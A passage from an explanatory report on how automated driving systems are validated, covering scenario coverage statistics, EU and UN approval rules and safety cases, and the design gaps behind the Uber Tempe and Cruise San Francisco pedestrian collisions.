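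The standard requires the probability of known hazardous scenarios to meet a validation target. For unknown ones, developers must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard does not specify how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how often they may occur, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk. One is to vary the parameters of known scenarios, systematically or at random. This finds new hazards in the scenarios already listed, but not new kinds of event.

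### Estimating how many types nobody has seen

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turned up only once, there are probably more to find. In a thesis on the StreetWise database, Celin used biologists' methods to estimate how many classes of scenario a vehicle may have to cope with.

The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas* (2025) describes as follows:

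chance that the next observation is a new type = types seen exactly once / all observations.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 traffic events of 200 types, and that 30 of those types occurred once and 12 occurred twice. The estimated chance that the next event is of a new type is 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%. A related estimator, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, gives the number of unseen types as 30² / (2 × 12), or about 38. *STADS* (2018), which applies such methods to software testing, treats this kind of estimate as a lower bound.

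The Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new types further recording will reveal. If the fleet records t times as many events again, the number is

Φ₁t − Φ₂t² + Φ₃t³ − Φ₄t⁴ + …,

where Φ₁ is the number of types seen once, Φ₂ the number seen twice, and so on. Another 5,000 events (t = 0.5) should reveal 15 − 3 + 0.75 − 0.19, or about 13 new types. For 30,000 more events (t = 3), the first four terms are 90, −108, 162 and −243, and the sum swings between large positive and negative values. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the original one. A developer can therefore forecast the next few months of discoveries reasonably well, but not the lifetime of a fleet many times larger.

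The 0.3% also does not determine how hard the remaining types are to find. They could be 30 types that each make up one event in 10,000, or 3,000 types that each make up one in a million. Another 30,000 events would reveal about 95% of the 30 types but only 3% of the 3,000. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a very long tail of rare types, as in the second case, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much, even if the system handles every known hazard.

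These estimates treat events as random draws from the same traffic, so recordings from Helmond would not support an estimate for Naples. The result also depends on how broadly engineers define the types, since merging the 30 rare ones into common types would reduce the estimate to zero. The formulas do not account for danger, so a new type counts the same whether it is an unusual but harmless way of parking or something the car would hit.

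### When the grid lacks a dimension

Testing all one million cut-ins in the earlier grid would not reveal the effect of a seventh parameter. Suppose this parameter is the colour of the other car, with ten possible values, and every simulated car is red. The tests cover 100% of the original grid but only 10% of the enlarged one. A system that fails to detect grey cars in rain could still pass every run, and no calculation on the results could reveal this failure because colour never varied.

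The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review reported one such case, in which a system can miss some pedestrians partly or entirely because of the colour of their clothing, for example when they blend into the background. Engineers could add clothing colour to the grid, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

de Gelder and colleagues also use colour as an example and point out that whether a description is complete depends on the system under test. Colour can be left out if the system does not react to it, as might be true of one without cameras. For a neural network trained on images, engineers may not know which features matter, so they cannot be sure which dimensions the grid needs. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, report 100% coverage of a parameter space in 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres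 at a T-junction. The simulations varied the car's speed, the time to collision and the friction of the road. Their steering strategies avoided a collision in 81% of cases, but whether a cyclist is in the space into which the car swerves is not one of the three parameters.

Real driving can reveal missing dimensions because nobody has to specify them in advance. VVM checks for them by comparing recordings with core scenarios. Waymo made a similar check and found that a quarter of its test-driving conflicts had no match in its database. Both checks work only if the recording contains the missing feature and a reviewer recognises that it matters.

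### Whether simulated results carry over to the road

All these projects move tests into simulation wherever possible, though VV Methods expects physical tests and real-world data to remain a key part of the process. Practitioners in Song and colleagues' review raised 12 questions, including how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality. The five who rated the questions gave this one 4.2 out of 5 for importance, compared with 3.2 for the question of which coverage metrics to use.

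The differences can arise in the model of the vehicle, the artificial sensor data or the behaviour that results from them. Scenario descriptions also leave out details that may affect a camera, such as the colours of background buildings. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want developers to document how they validated every tool in the chain, including the software that selects scenarios and the models of sensors, vehicles and people.

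Small errors matter most in the hardest cases. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and already braking, with a stationary vehicle 27 metres ahead. If it decelerates at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, with 2 metres to spare. If the real tyres have 10% less grip than the simulated ones, it decelerates at 7.2 m/s² and hits the vehicle at about 3.3 metres per second. Importance sampling makes this problem worse because it concentrates the runs on cases with small margins.

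Engineers can repeat a sample of the simulated runs on a track, but a small sample is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. If 30 track runs all have the same outcome as in simulation, then by the rule of three the two could still disagree in up to about 10% of such cases. In the importance-sampling example, the system crashed in 5% of the hard cut-ins. If the disagreements were all crashes that the simulator missed, the true crash rate could be 15%. Reducing the possible disagreement to 1% would take about 300 matching track runs, all of them hard cut-ins, which are the most dangerous kind to stage.

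## The EU regulation of 2022, the UN regulation of 2026 and the limits of a finite list

A company can leave its coverage target open during research, but before the vehicle goes on sale, an approval authority has to decide whether the maker has considered enough situations. That decision largely did not arise under UN Regulation 157, because three scenarios seemed enough for its narrow motorway scope. The EU's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles names about ten scenarios and requires the maker to find the rest. The UN regulation of 2026 relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, the maker has to show that its tests cover the ODD well enough.

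### The minimum list in the EU regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers must use the scenarios it lists wherever they are relevant to the operational design domain (ODD).

| Scenario | What the ADS must do |
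|---|---|
| Changing lanes | Meet the thresholds in UN Regulation 157 |
| Turning into or across traffic that has priority | Leave the other driver time to react and brake gently |
| Vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless another vehicle has cut in |
| Cut-in | Avoid a collision above a set time to collision |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses in plain view | Avoid a collision at up to 60 km/h, if the pedestrian moves at no more than 5 km/h or the cyclist at no more than 15 km/h |
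| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstacle | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
| Entering and leaving a motorway | Match the traffic, signal, and not slow needlessly before the exit |
| Toll station | Choose the right gate and speed |
| Valet parking | Handle the relevant scenarios above, with special attention to children and prams |

For turning, the regulation assumes that the driver with priority reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, such a driver needs 53 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.8 seconds at that speed. If an ADS turned across the road when the other car was three seconds away, that driver would have to brake harder than the regulation allows to stop in time.

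The cut-in threshold has the same form as the one in Regulation 157:

time to collision > u / (2 × β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where u is the speed difference, β the hardest braking, ρ the time before braking starts and τ the time it takes to build up. For most vehicles, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 8 metres per second, the threshold is 0.92 seconds, compared with 1.02 under Regulation 157, so the driverless vehicle has to cope with slightly closer cut-ins.

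If passengers are standing or unbelted, the formula for a vehicle cutting in assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², and the threshold rises to 1.83 seconds. At this speed difference, a shuttle is therefore required to avoid a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead only if its passengers are belted. For pedestrians and cyclists, the assumed braking stays at 6 m/s² even if passengers are standing. The regulation thus gives avoiding a pedestrian or cyclist priority over keeping passengers from falling. Censi and colleagues wanted public rules to decide priorities of this kind. The regulation also forbids the ADS to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to put lives outside the vehicle below those inside.

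Some of the numbers are lenient. If a child runs out from behind a van in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car has slowed to 30 km/h when it hits the child, it satisfies the item on hidden pedestrians. The maker must still meet a general requirement to anticipate such dangers, but that requirement includes no number. Makers may also depart from the listed values if they document their own assumptions, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and support the assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

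### The duty to find the rest

The maker must generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures. The regulation distinguishes between nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (which call for emergency action) and failure scenarios (in which part of the ADS or the vehicle breaks down). Makers can derive scenarios from data, such as recordings and accident records, or from experts' analysis of what could go wrong.

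An appendix describes the procedure, which would work as follows for a shuttle in the grounds of a hospital.

1. The engineers list what the ODD contains, such as narrow roads, rain, ambulances and people in wheelchairs.
2. They list what each road user or object might do. A wheelchair user might cross at a crossing, cross elsewhere or wait at the kerb.
3. They match each event with a response, such as yielding, slowing or stopping.
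4. They choose values for the speeds and distances, and justify them with recordings, accident studies or evidence of how people really drive.

For critical scenarios, the maker should also consider values beyond those already in a database. If the shortest recorded cut-in gap is 5 metres, the maker should still consider 3 metres. This is more demanding than taking the range that captures 99% of recorded values.

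The appendix's sample tables for the second and third steps don't match. The table of objects includes animals and debris, but the table of responses has no entry for either. Debris is listed only as lying still in the lane, although the performance requirements elsewhere mention a lost load that appears suddenly. The tables are only examples, but they show how a list can include a situation without anyone having planned a response to it.

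The regulation also leaves unclear how unlikely a scenario must be before the ADS no longer has to handle it. It defines critical scenarios partly as unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", yet requires the ADS to handle all the reasonably foreseeable ones. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats foreseeability as a continuum and sets no cutoff. It describes hard braking by another driver as unreasonable but fairly likely, and a sudden cut-in followed by full braking on a clear fast road as extremely unlikely.

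Whether an event is foreseeable also depends on the size of the fleet. A private driver will probably never encounter an event that occurs once in 10 million km. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day at an average of 40 km/h, would cover about 263 million km a year and encounter it about 26 times. After the first year, the manufacturer could hardly call the event unforeseeable, which is one reason for requiring reports from vehicles in service.

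### One death in ten million hours

The regulation's only overall safety figure is in a footnote, which suggests that makers could consider a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

A maker would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets this limit, according to the rule of three. A hundred vehicles running day and night would take 34 years to drive that many hours. Because the limit is set per hour, it also becomes stricter per mile as vehicles go faster. At an average of 25 miles per hour it equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the US rate, and at 60 miles per hour it equals 0.17.

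In their guide, Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example and that makers define their own acceptance criteria and may use any metric, quantitative or qualitative, that they can justify. The legal test is whether the system poses more risk than human drivers in comparable services. The guide compares a robotaxi with a taxi and a driverless truck with an ordinary truck. If no comparable data exist, makers can propose assumptions based on expert judgment.

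They also warn that drivers in fatal crashes are not typical of competent and careful drivers, so a system that only matches the average death rate may drive worse than a careful person. They suggest that makers could set a stricter threshold to compensate, but do not require it.

A single rate can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose taxi drivers would cause ten deaths over some distance, two of them cyclists, and an ADS would cause five, four of them cyclists. Total deaths would halve, but cyclist deaths would double. According to DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, a 2024 UN working document proposed comparing ADSs with conventional vehicles in each relevant scenario, which would reveal such a shift. However, each comparison would need its own data, and cyclist deaths are rarer than deaths overall.

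### More detailed tests for valet parking

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which replaced one diagram in the list of scenarios but did not change the list's thresholds or the indicative death rate. The main addition was an annex on valet parking, so that the EU could begin to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

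The new annex has a longer and more concrete list than the original regulation. In one test, the tester places an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop, then continue once the object is gone. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for additional scenarios from the ODD.

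A parking system must also avoid colliding with anything cutting in, crossing or standing in its path in the direction of travel. The regulation can be this strict because the cars are slow. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 0.6 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes act. At the annex's maximum of 30 km/h, the braking distance alone is 5.8 metres, so the car would have to slow down wherever a child could step out from between parked cars.

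The test's weak point is the choice of object. The annex defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. Under a literal reading, a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could be tested with a larger dummy. An authority could object under the general duty to avoid all collisions, but only if it noticed the problem.

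### What a regulator's list can prove

France asked in 2024 whether regulators should publish finite lists of scenarios at all. DGITM had promoted methods that generate many scenarios by combining road layouts, road users and conditions. It acknowledged that these methods don't demonstrate safety, because they leave three things unverified:

- that the maker has not omitted a reasonably foreseeable scenario;
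- that the design includes a response to every foreseeable scenario;
- that each response is safe enough.

A self-driving system can fail to handle a mattress sliding off a car roof in any of three ways. The engineers may never have thought of it. They may have listed it but planned no response, as in the sample tables of the EU regulation. Or they may have programmed the car to swerve without checking whether a motorcycle is alongside.

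A regulator's list can help with the first two. DGITM proposes that if a maker's design ignores a listed scenario within the system's ODD, the regulator may suspect that the maker has not met its duty to consider what is foreseeable. But a safe response to every listed scenario would not prove that the system is safe. If it did, the regulator would become responsible for choosing the right scenarios, whereas the law places that responsibility on industry.

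An omission is stronger evidence of carelessness than a complete match is of care. Suppose a careful maker overlooks at least one item on the list 5% of the time and a careless maker 60% of the time. The careless maker is then 12 times as likely to omit an item, but the careful maker is only about 2.4 times (0.95 / 0.40) as likely to match the whole list. Once the regulator publishes the list, a careless maker can copy it, so a match is almost no evidence about either maker.

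Regulators can draw up such a list in two ways. They can select the most representative or severe of the generated scenarios, which in theory requires mathematical rigor. They can also ask experts, as NHTSA did for its lists of 2007 and 2018, but then it is hard to document that the list is representative. DGITM tried the expert route at a seminar in September 2024, and the participants thought of scenarios that were missing from existing lists. This was useful for the French list and showed that the earlier lists were incomplete.

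DGITM concludes that regulators should list broad families of scenarios, described in words or with ranges, and leave the exact values to the maker. The maker would explain which families fall outside its ODD. For the others, it would identify the most severe cases that its system must handle.

### The severity envelope

The "severity envelope" is the boundary formed by those most severe cases. DGITM reasons that if the system responds safely to the cases on the boundary, it will respond safely to all the cases inside it, such as the same situation at a lower speed or in better visibility. The maker could then test the boundary cases and skip most of the others.

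For pure braking, the reasoning is sound. Take a car that starts to brake half a second after another car cuts in, and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs a gap of at least

gap = 0.5 × u + u² / 12,

which is 9.3 metres at a speed difference of 8 metres per second, 18 metres at 12 and 29.3 metres at 16. These points lie on a curve that separates the cut-ins it can survive from those it can't. A car that passes on the curve will also pass with a longer gap or a smaller speed difference, provided it reacts equally fast and brakes equally hard.

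That proviso is crucial because the assumption covers the whole system, not only the brakes. A more severe scenario has to be harder for perception, planning and control alike. A child 60 metres away is easier to brake for than one 20 metres away, but appears smaller in the camera image and may be harder to detect. A pedestrian who walks slowly gives the car more time, but the software may wrongly classify the pedestrian as waiting.

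Even a simple rule-based planner can fail in a milder case. In simulations by Mattas and colleagues, the RSS car failed when it braked for a vehicle drifting very gradually into its path. An engineer who ranked such cases by the other vehicle's sideways speed would have placed this one well inside the envelope.

Learned systems give engineers more reason for doubt, because nobody specifies which features the network responds to. In the case from Song and colleagues' review, the system missed a pedestrian because of clothing colour. Such a pedestrian could be walking slowly across a dry road in daylight, far inside an envelope drawn from speed and visibility. The system could fail this easier case even if it passes at night with a running pedestrian in a light coat. The example is a report from a single company and gives no failure rate, but one such case is enough to show that a system that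 is safe on the envelope's surface is not necessarily safe inside it.

Adding clothing colour as another dimension would extend the envelope to cover this failure, but colour has no obvious "hard" end. Engineers who do not know which end of a parameter is harder must test both, along with every combination of the other values. In a grid of six parameters with ten values each, 74% of the million cases have at least one parameter at an extreme. The envelope saves much testing only when engineers already know what makes a case hard.

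DGITM also mentions choosing concrete tests at random within the envelope, which would check the assumption directly. If the system fails in 0.1% of cases inside the envelope, 300 random runs have a 26% chance of finding at least one failure, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. Random choice also guards against tuning the system to known tests, although DGITM accepts in *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023) that more random sampling increases the burden.

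### Two UN texts

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the forum developed them together to keep the technical requirements aligned, because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, and the Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

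Neither text became binding everywhere on adoption. The Global Technical Regulation was adopted on 24 June (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

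The central requirement is that an ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Regulation 157 uses a similar phrase but also provides reference drivers with specified reaction times and braking rates. The new texts leave manufacturers to explain what the phrase means for their systems. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which proposes wording for the official guidance, describes the driver as a general concept for comparison. A manufacturer might simulate a reference driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, or specify how a careful person behaves in each situation. The proposal does not treat any approach as better than another, and it allows manufacturers to combine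 several.

The choice of driver model can change the verdict. In the low-speed drift described earlier, the older reference driver in Regulation 157 crashes, but a driver model that reacts when the drift begins avoids the crash. Under the new texts, a manufacturer could argue for either model, and an assessor would have to judge the argument.

At a session in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests and pass criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers' main duties are to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS, show that their test environments are credible, monitor vehicles after release, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

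### Coverage as part of the approval

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, wrote the most detailed public account of the coverage rules, *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, which quotes the regulation paragraph by paragraph. The maker must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, covering "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations", and how it selects which ones to test. The selection has to include scenarios in which the ADS must start its fallback, such as pulling over when a sensor fails.

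The safety case must then state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors check whether the tests suit the claims "in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". They can treat a safety case as robust only if the evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edges of the ODD. Coverage can refer both to the scenarios tested and to the behavioural competencies the system demonstrated. The distinction matters because a car could stop at the kerb in each of a thousand merging scenarios, which would cover the scenarios but not demonstrate that the car can merge.

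Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and assessors consider the three together. A manufacturer might simulate 20,000 cut-ins, repeat 300 of them on a track to check the simulator, and drive on public roads to look for cut-ins missing from the list.

The passages Foretellix quotes do not fully support its claim that, according to the standard, miles driven are not evidence. The standard requires real-road testing as one of three sources of evidence. Still, total mileage is little evidence of coverage without a record of what the vehicle encountered, and Foretellix, which sells coverage tools, has an obvious interest in making that point forcefully.

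### How a safety case works

A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument that others can inspect. One claim in the hospital shuttle's safety case might be that the shuttle handles cut-ins at least as well as a careful driver. The argument for it could have four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the cut-ins that happen on the site | 400 hours of recordings | Did anyone record in winter, or during an ambulance call? |
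| The shuttle avoids every collision the reference driver avoids | 20,000 simulated runs | Who chose the reference driver's reaction time? |
| The simulator predicts the outcome correctly | 300 matching runs on a track | Were these the hard cases or the easy ones? |
| The maker will detect mistakes in the first three claims | Monitoring after release | How many vehicles are there, and how soon would a problem show? |

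The argument fails if any of these claims fails. A list of passed tests would include the 20,000 runs but would not show that they depend on the recordings and the simulator. The format also lets a maker use evidence other than tests, such as an analysis showing that a barrier keeps other vehicles off part of the route.

The US standards organisation UL published an earlier version of this approach in 2020. Its standard UL 4600, for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case and independent assessment, but does not prescribe particular road tests or an acceptable accident rate. It contains long lists of hazards, faults and conditions that the safety case should address. Some entries are compulsory, and a maker can leave out others if it gives a reason. The lists help engineers consider what they might have missed, and DGITM proposes a similar role for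 a regulator's list.

A safety case can still be persuasive but wrong. The maker writes it knowing which conclusion it needs, and may look harder for evidence that supports its claims than for evidence against them. The assessor's questions in the table are therefore as important as the evidence, and asking them takes considerable expertise in simulation, statistics and machine learning.

### Makers that set their own targets

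The first argument for leaving methods and targets to makers is that systems vary. A parking shuttle and a motorway truck share few scenarios, and a threshold suited to one would be useless or impossible to meet for the other. Gardner describes the Global Technical Regulation as technology-neutral and performance-based, so a maker can adopt a new kind of sensor or planner without waiting for the law to change. A general duty to cover foreseeable situations also applies to situations that regulators have not thought of, and makers have less of a fixed test to tune their systems to. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also contrasts the safety-case approach with a single, bright-line performance metric.

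The objection is that a company with a product to sell decides how much evidence is enough. Two makers might each test a cut-in with six parameters, each of which can take ten values. The first sets a goal of using every value at least once and reports 100% coverage, which can take as few as ten runs. The second sets a goal of covering every combination of values for any three parameters and reports 95% coverage after many hundreds of runs. The second maker's evidence is much stronger, even though its percentage is lower. A competent assessor would notice this, but the passages that Foretellix quotes require only "reasonable" coverage and set no minimum, so the assessor would have to argue about what is reasonable with a maker that knows the system better.

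Under the 1958 agreement's system of mutual recognition, one authority's approval is valid in other member countries, so a manufacturer might prefer the authority that is easiest to satisfy. According to the UNECE record, Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competence applied to countries that receive approvals, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to those that grant them. The receiving countries therefore depend on the expertise of the authority that did the assessment.

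Official guidance should make assessments more consistent. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption, so the first applicants under Regulation 185 may have only a draft. Some governments want more detail in the rules themselves, and China's representative announced a national regulation based on the global text with "additional and more detailed provisions". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments to the UN texts. In the US, NHTSA's separate rulemaking also aims for repeatable tests.

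Combining a short compulsory list, like the EU's, with a safety case seems better than relying on either alone. The list gives every assessor a few results that can be compared between makers, and the safety case covers everything else. Regulators could also require makers to report coverage by one common measure alongside their own. The common measure would be imperfect, like all known measures, but it would prevent a maker from reporting only a measure chosen because its system scores well on it.

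Experience on the road is the main way to find out that a target was too lenient. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that, under the EU regulation, makers must notify authorities without delay if a vehicle with its ADS engaged is in a collision that causes damage above a threshold or injures someone who then needs medical care. Makers have a month to report problems that need a remedy, and they must report overall performance every year.

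How quickly such reports reveal a mistake depends on its size. Suppose a maker claims one death in ten million hours, and 1,500 of its vehicles each run 12 hours a day. They accumulate 6.6 million hours in a year, with 0.66 expected deaths if the claim is true. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance of a year without a death is only about 0.1%, so the reports would almost certainly reveal the error. If the rate is twice as high, that chance is 27%, compared with 52% if the claim is true, so the authority could learn very little from a first year without a death. Injuries and minor collisions are more frequent, so they are more useful for early warning, provided that the maker recognises and reports them.

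## The Uber and Cruise collisions and what their specifications left out

Reports from vehicles in service reveal a mistake only after something has gone wrong, but investigators can then trace it in detail, as they did after two collisions with pedestrians. The first involved a test vehicle run by Uber in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The second involved a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in San Francisco in October 2023. Investigators found no failed sensor or computer in either case. Both vehicles largely did what their developers had designed them to do, so the records show where the design was wrong or incomplete.

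### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

Uber's vehicle, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph on a lit road at night, with a test operator at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the vehicle's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the software gave her and the paths it predicted for her.

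| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
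| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, which was a list of its earlier positions. The goal depended on the label the software had assigned to the object. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally expected to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again from a single position, which gives no speed or direction. A person crossing at 1.4 metres per second moves far enough sideways in one second to show that they aren't travelling along the lane, but the software can detect this only if it still has the position from a second earlier.

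The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the developers had not provided for people crossing there. The software could have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if it had kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough, but it never gave Herzberg that label. Whenever it briefly kept labelling her as a car or cyclist, it expected her to move along the next lane.

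At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had reclassified the object as a bicycle in the SUV's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around it.

### The second without braking

Uber's developers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a step called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over but received no alert. After that, the software braked if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

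The recorded speeds put the SUV about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance would have required

19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s².

The braking needed to avoid Herzberg was above the software's limit of 7 m/s², although police tests on the same road found that the SUV could brake at an average of about 9 m/s². The software therefore waited for a second, then began to slow the SUV gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

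Unlike the missing provision for crossing pedestrians, the delay was a deliberate trade-off. According to NTSB, Uber introduced it to keep false alarms from making the vehicle brake or swerve violently. A car that brakes needlessly may also be hit from behind. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, though NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

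A rough calculation shows that most of the opportunity to prevent the collision had passed before the disputed second began. If the SUV had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. But the software had detected an object 5.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 100 metres away, and braking at 2 m/s² from that point would have stopped the SUV in time.

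The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems. In Volvo's simulations, this system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

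### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a phone. The phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

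The Board also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. The Board found that two further factors contributed to the crash. Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

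Uber already knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car. Uber trained its operators for this situation but gave the software no corresponding goal. DGITM warned of this gap when it distinguished between listing a scenario and designing a response to it.

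### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

The fullest account of the second collision is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The annex still includes a detailed timeline and some findings unfavourable to Cruise.

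The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing at the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) considers this a possible breach of California's traffic rules on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks.

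The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own and did not check whether the two might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 6.6 metres ahead of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, after detecting that something occupied the space ahead, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

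Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her altogether if it had started to brake at the moment she landed. A human driver could hardly have done that, because people typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. The first impact may therefore count as unpreventable by the standard of a competent and careful human driver. Exponent also says the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which would have left the software 2.1 seconds to begin braking. Koopman notes that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions, so comparing them with human reaction times holds them to a lower standard than the industry advertises.

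### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. It started moving again roughly a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

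Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's response to a collision depended on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would pull over after many collisions and stay where it was after others. In the San Francisco collision, several steps in choosing the response went wrong.

1. The software correctly detected a collision. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference to the response.
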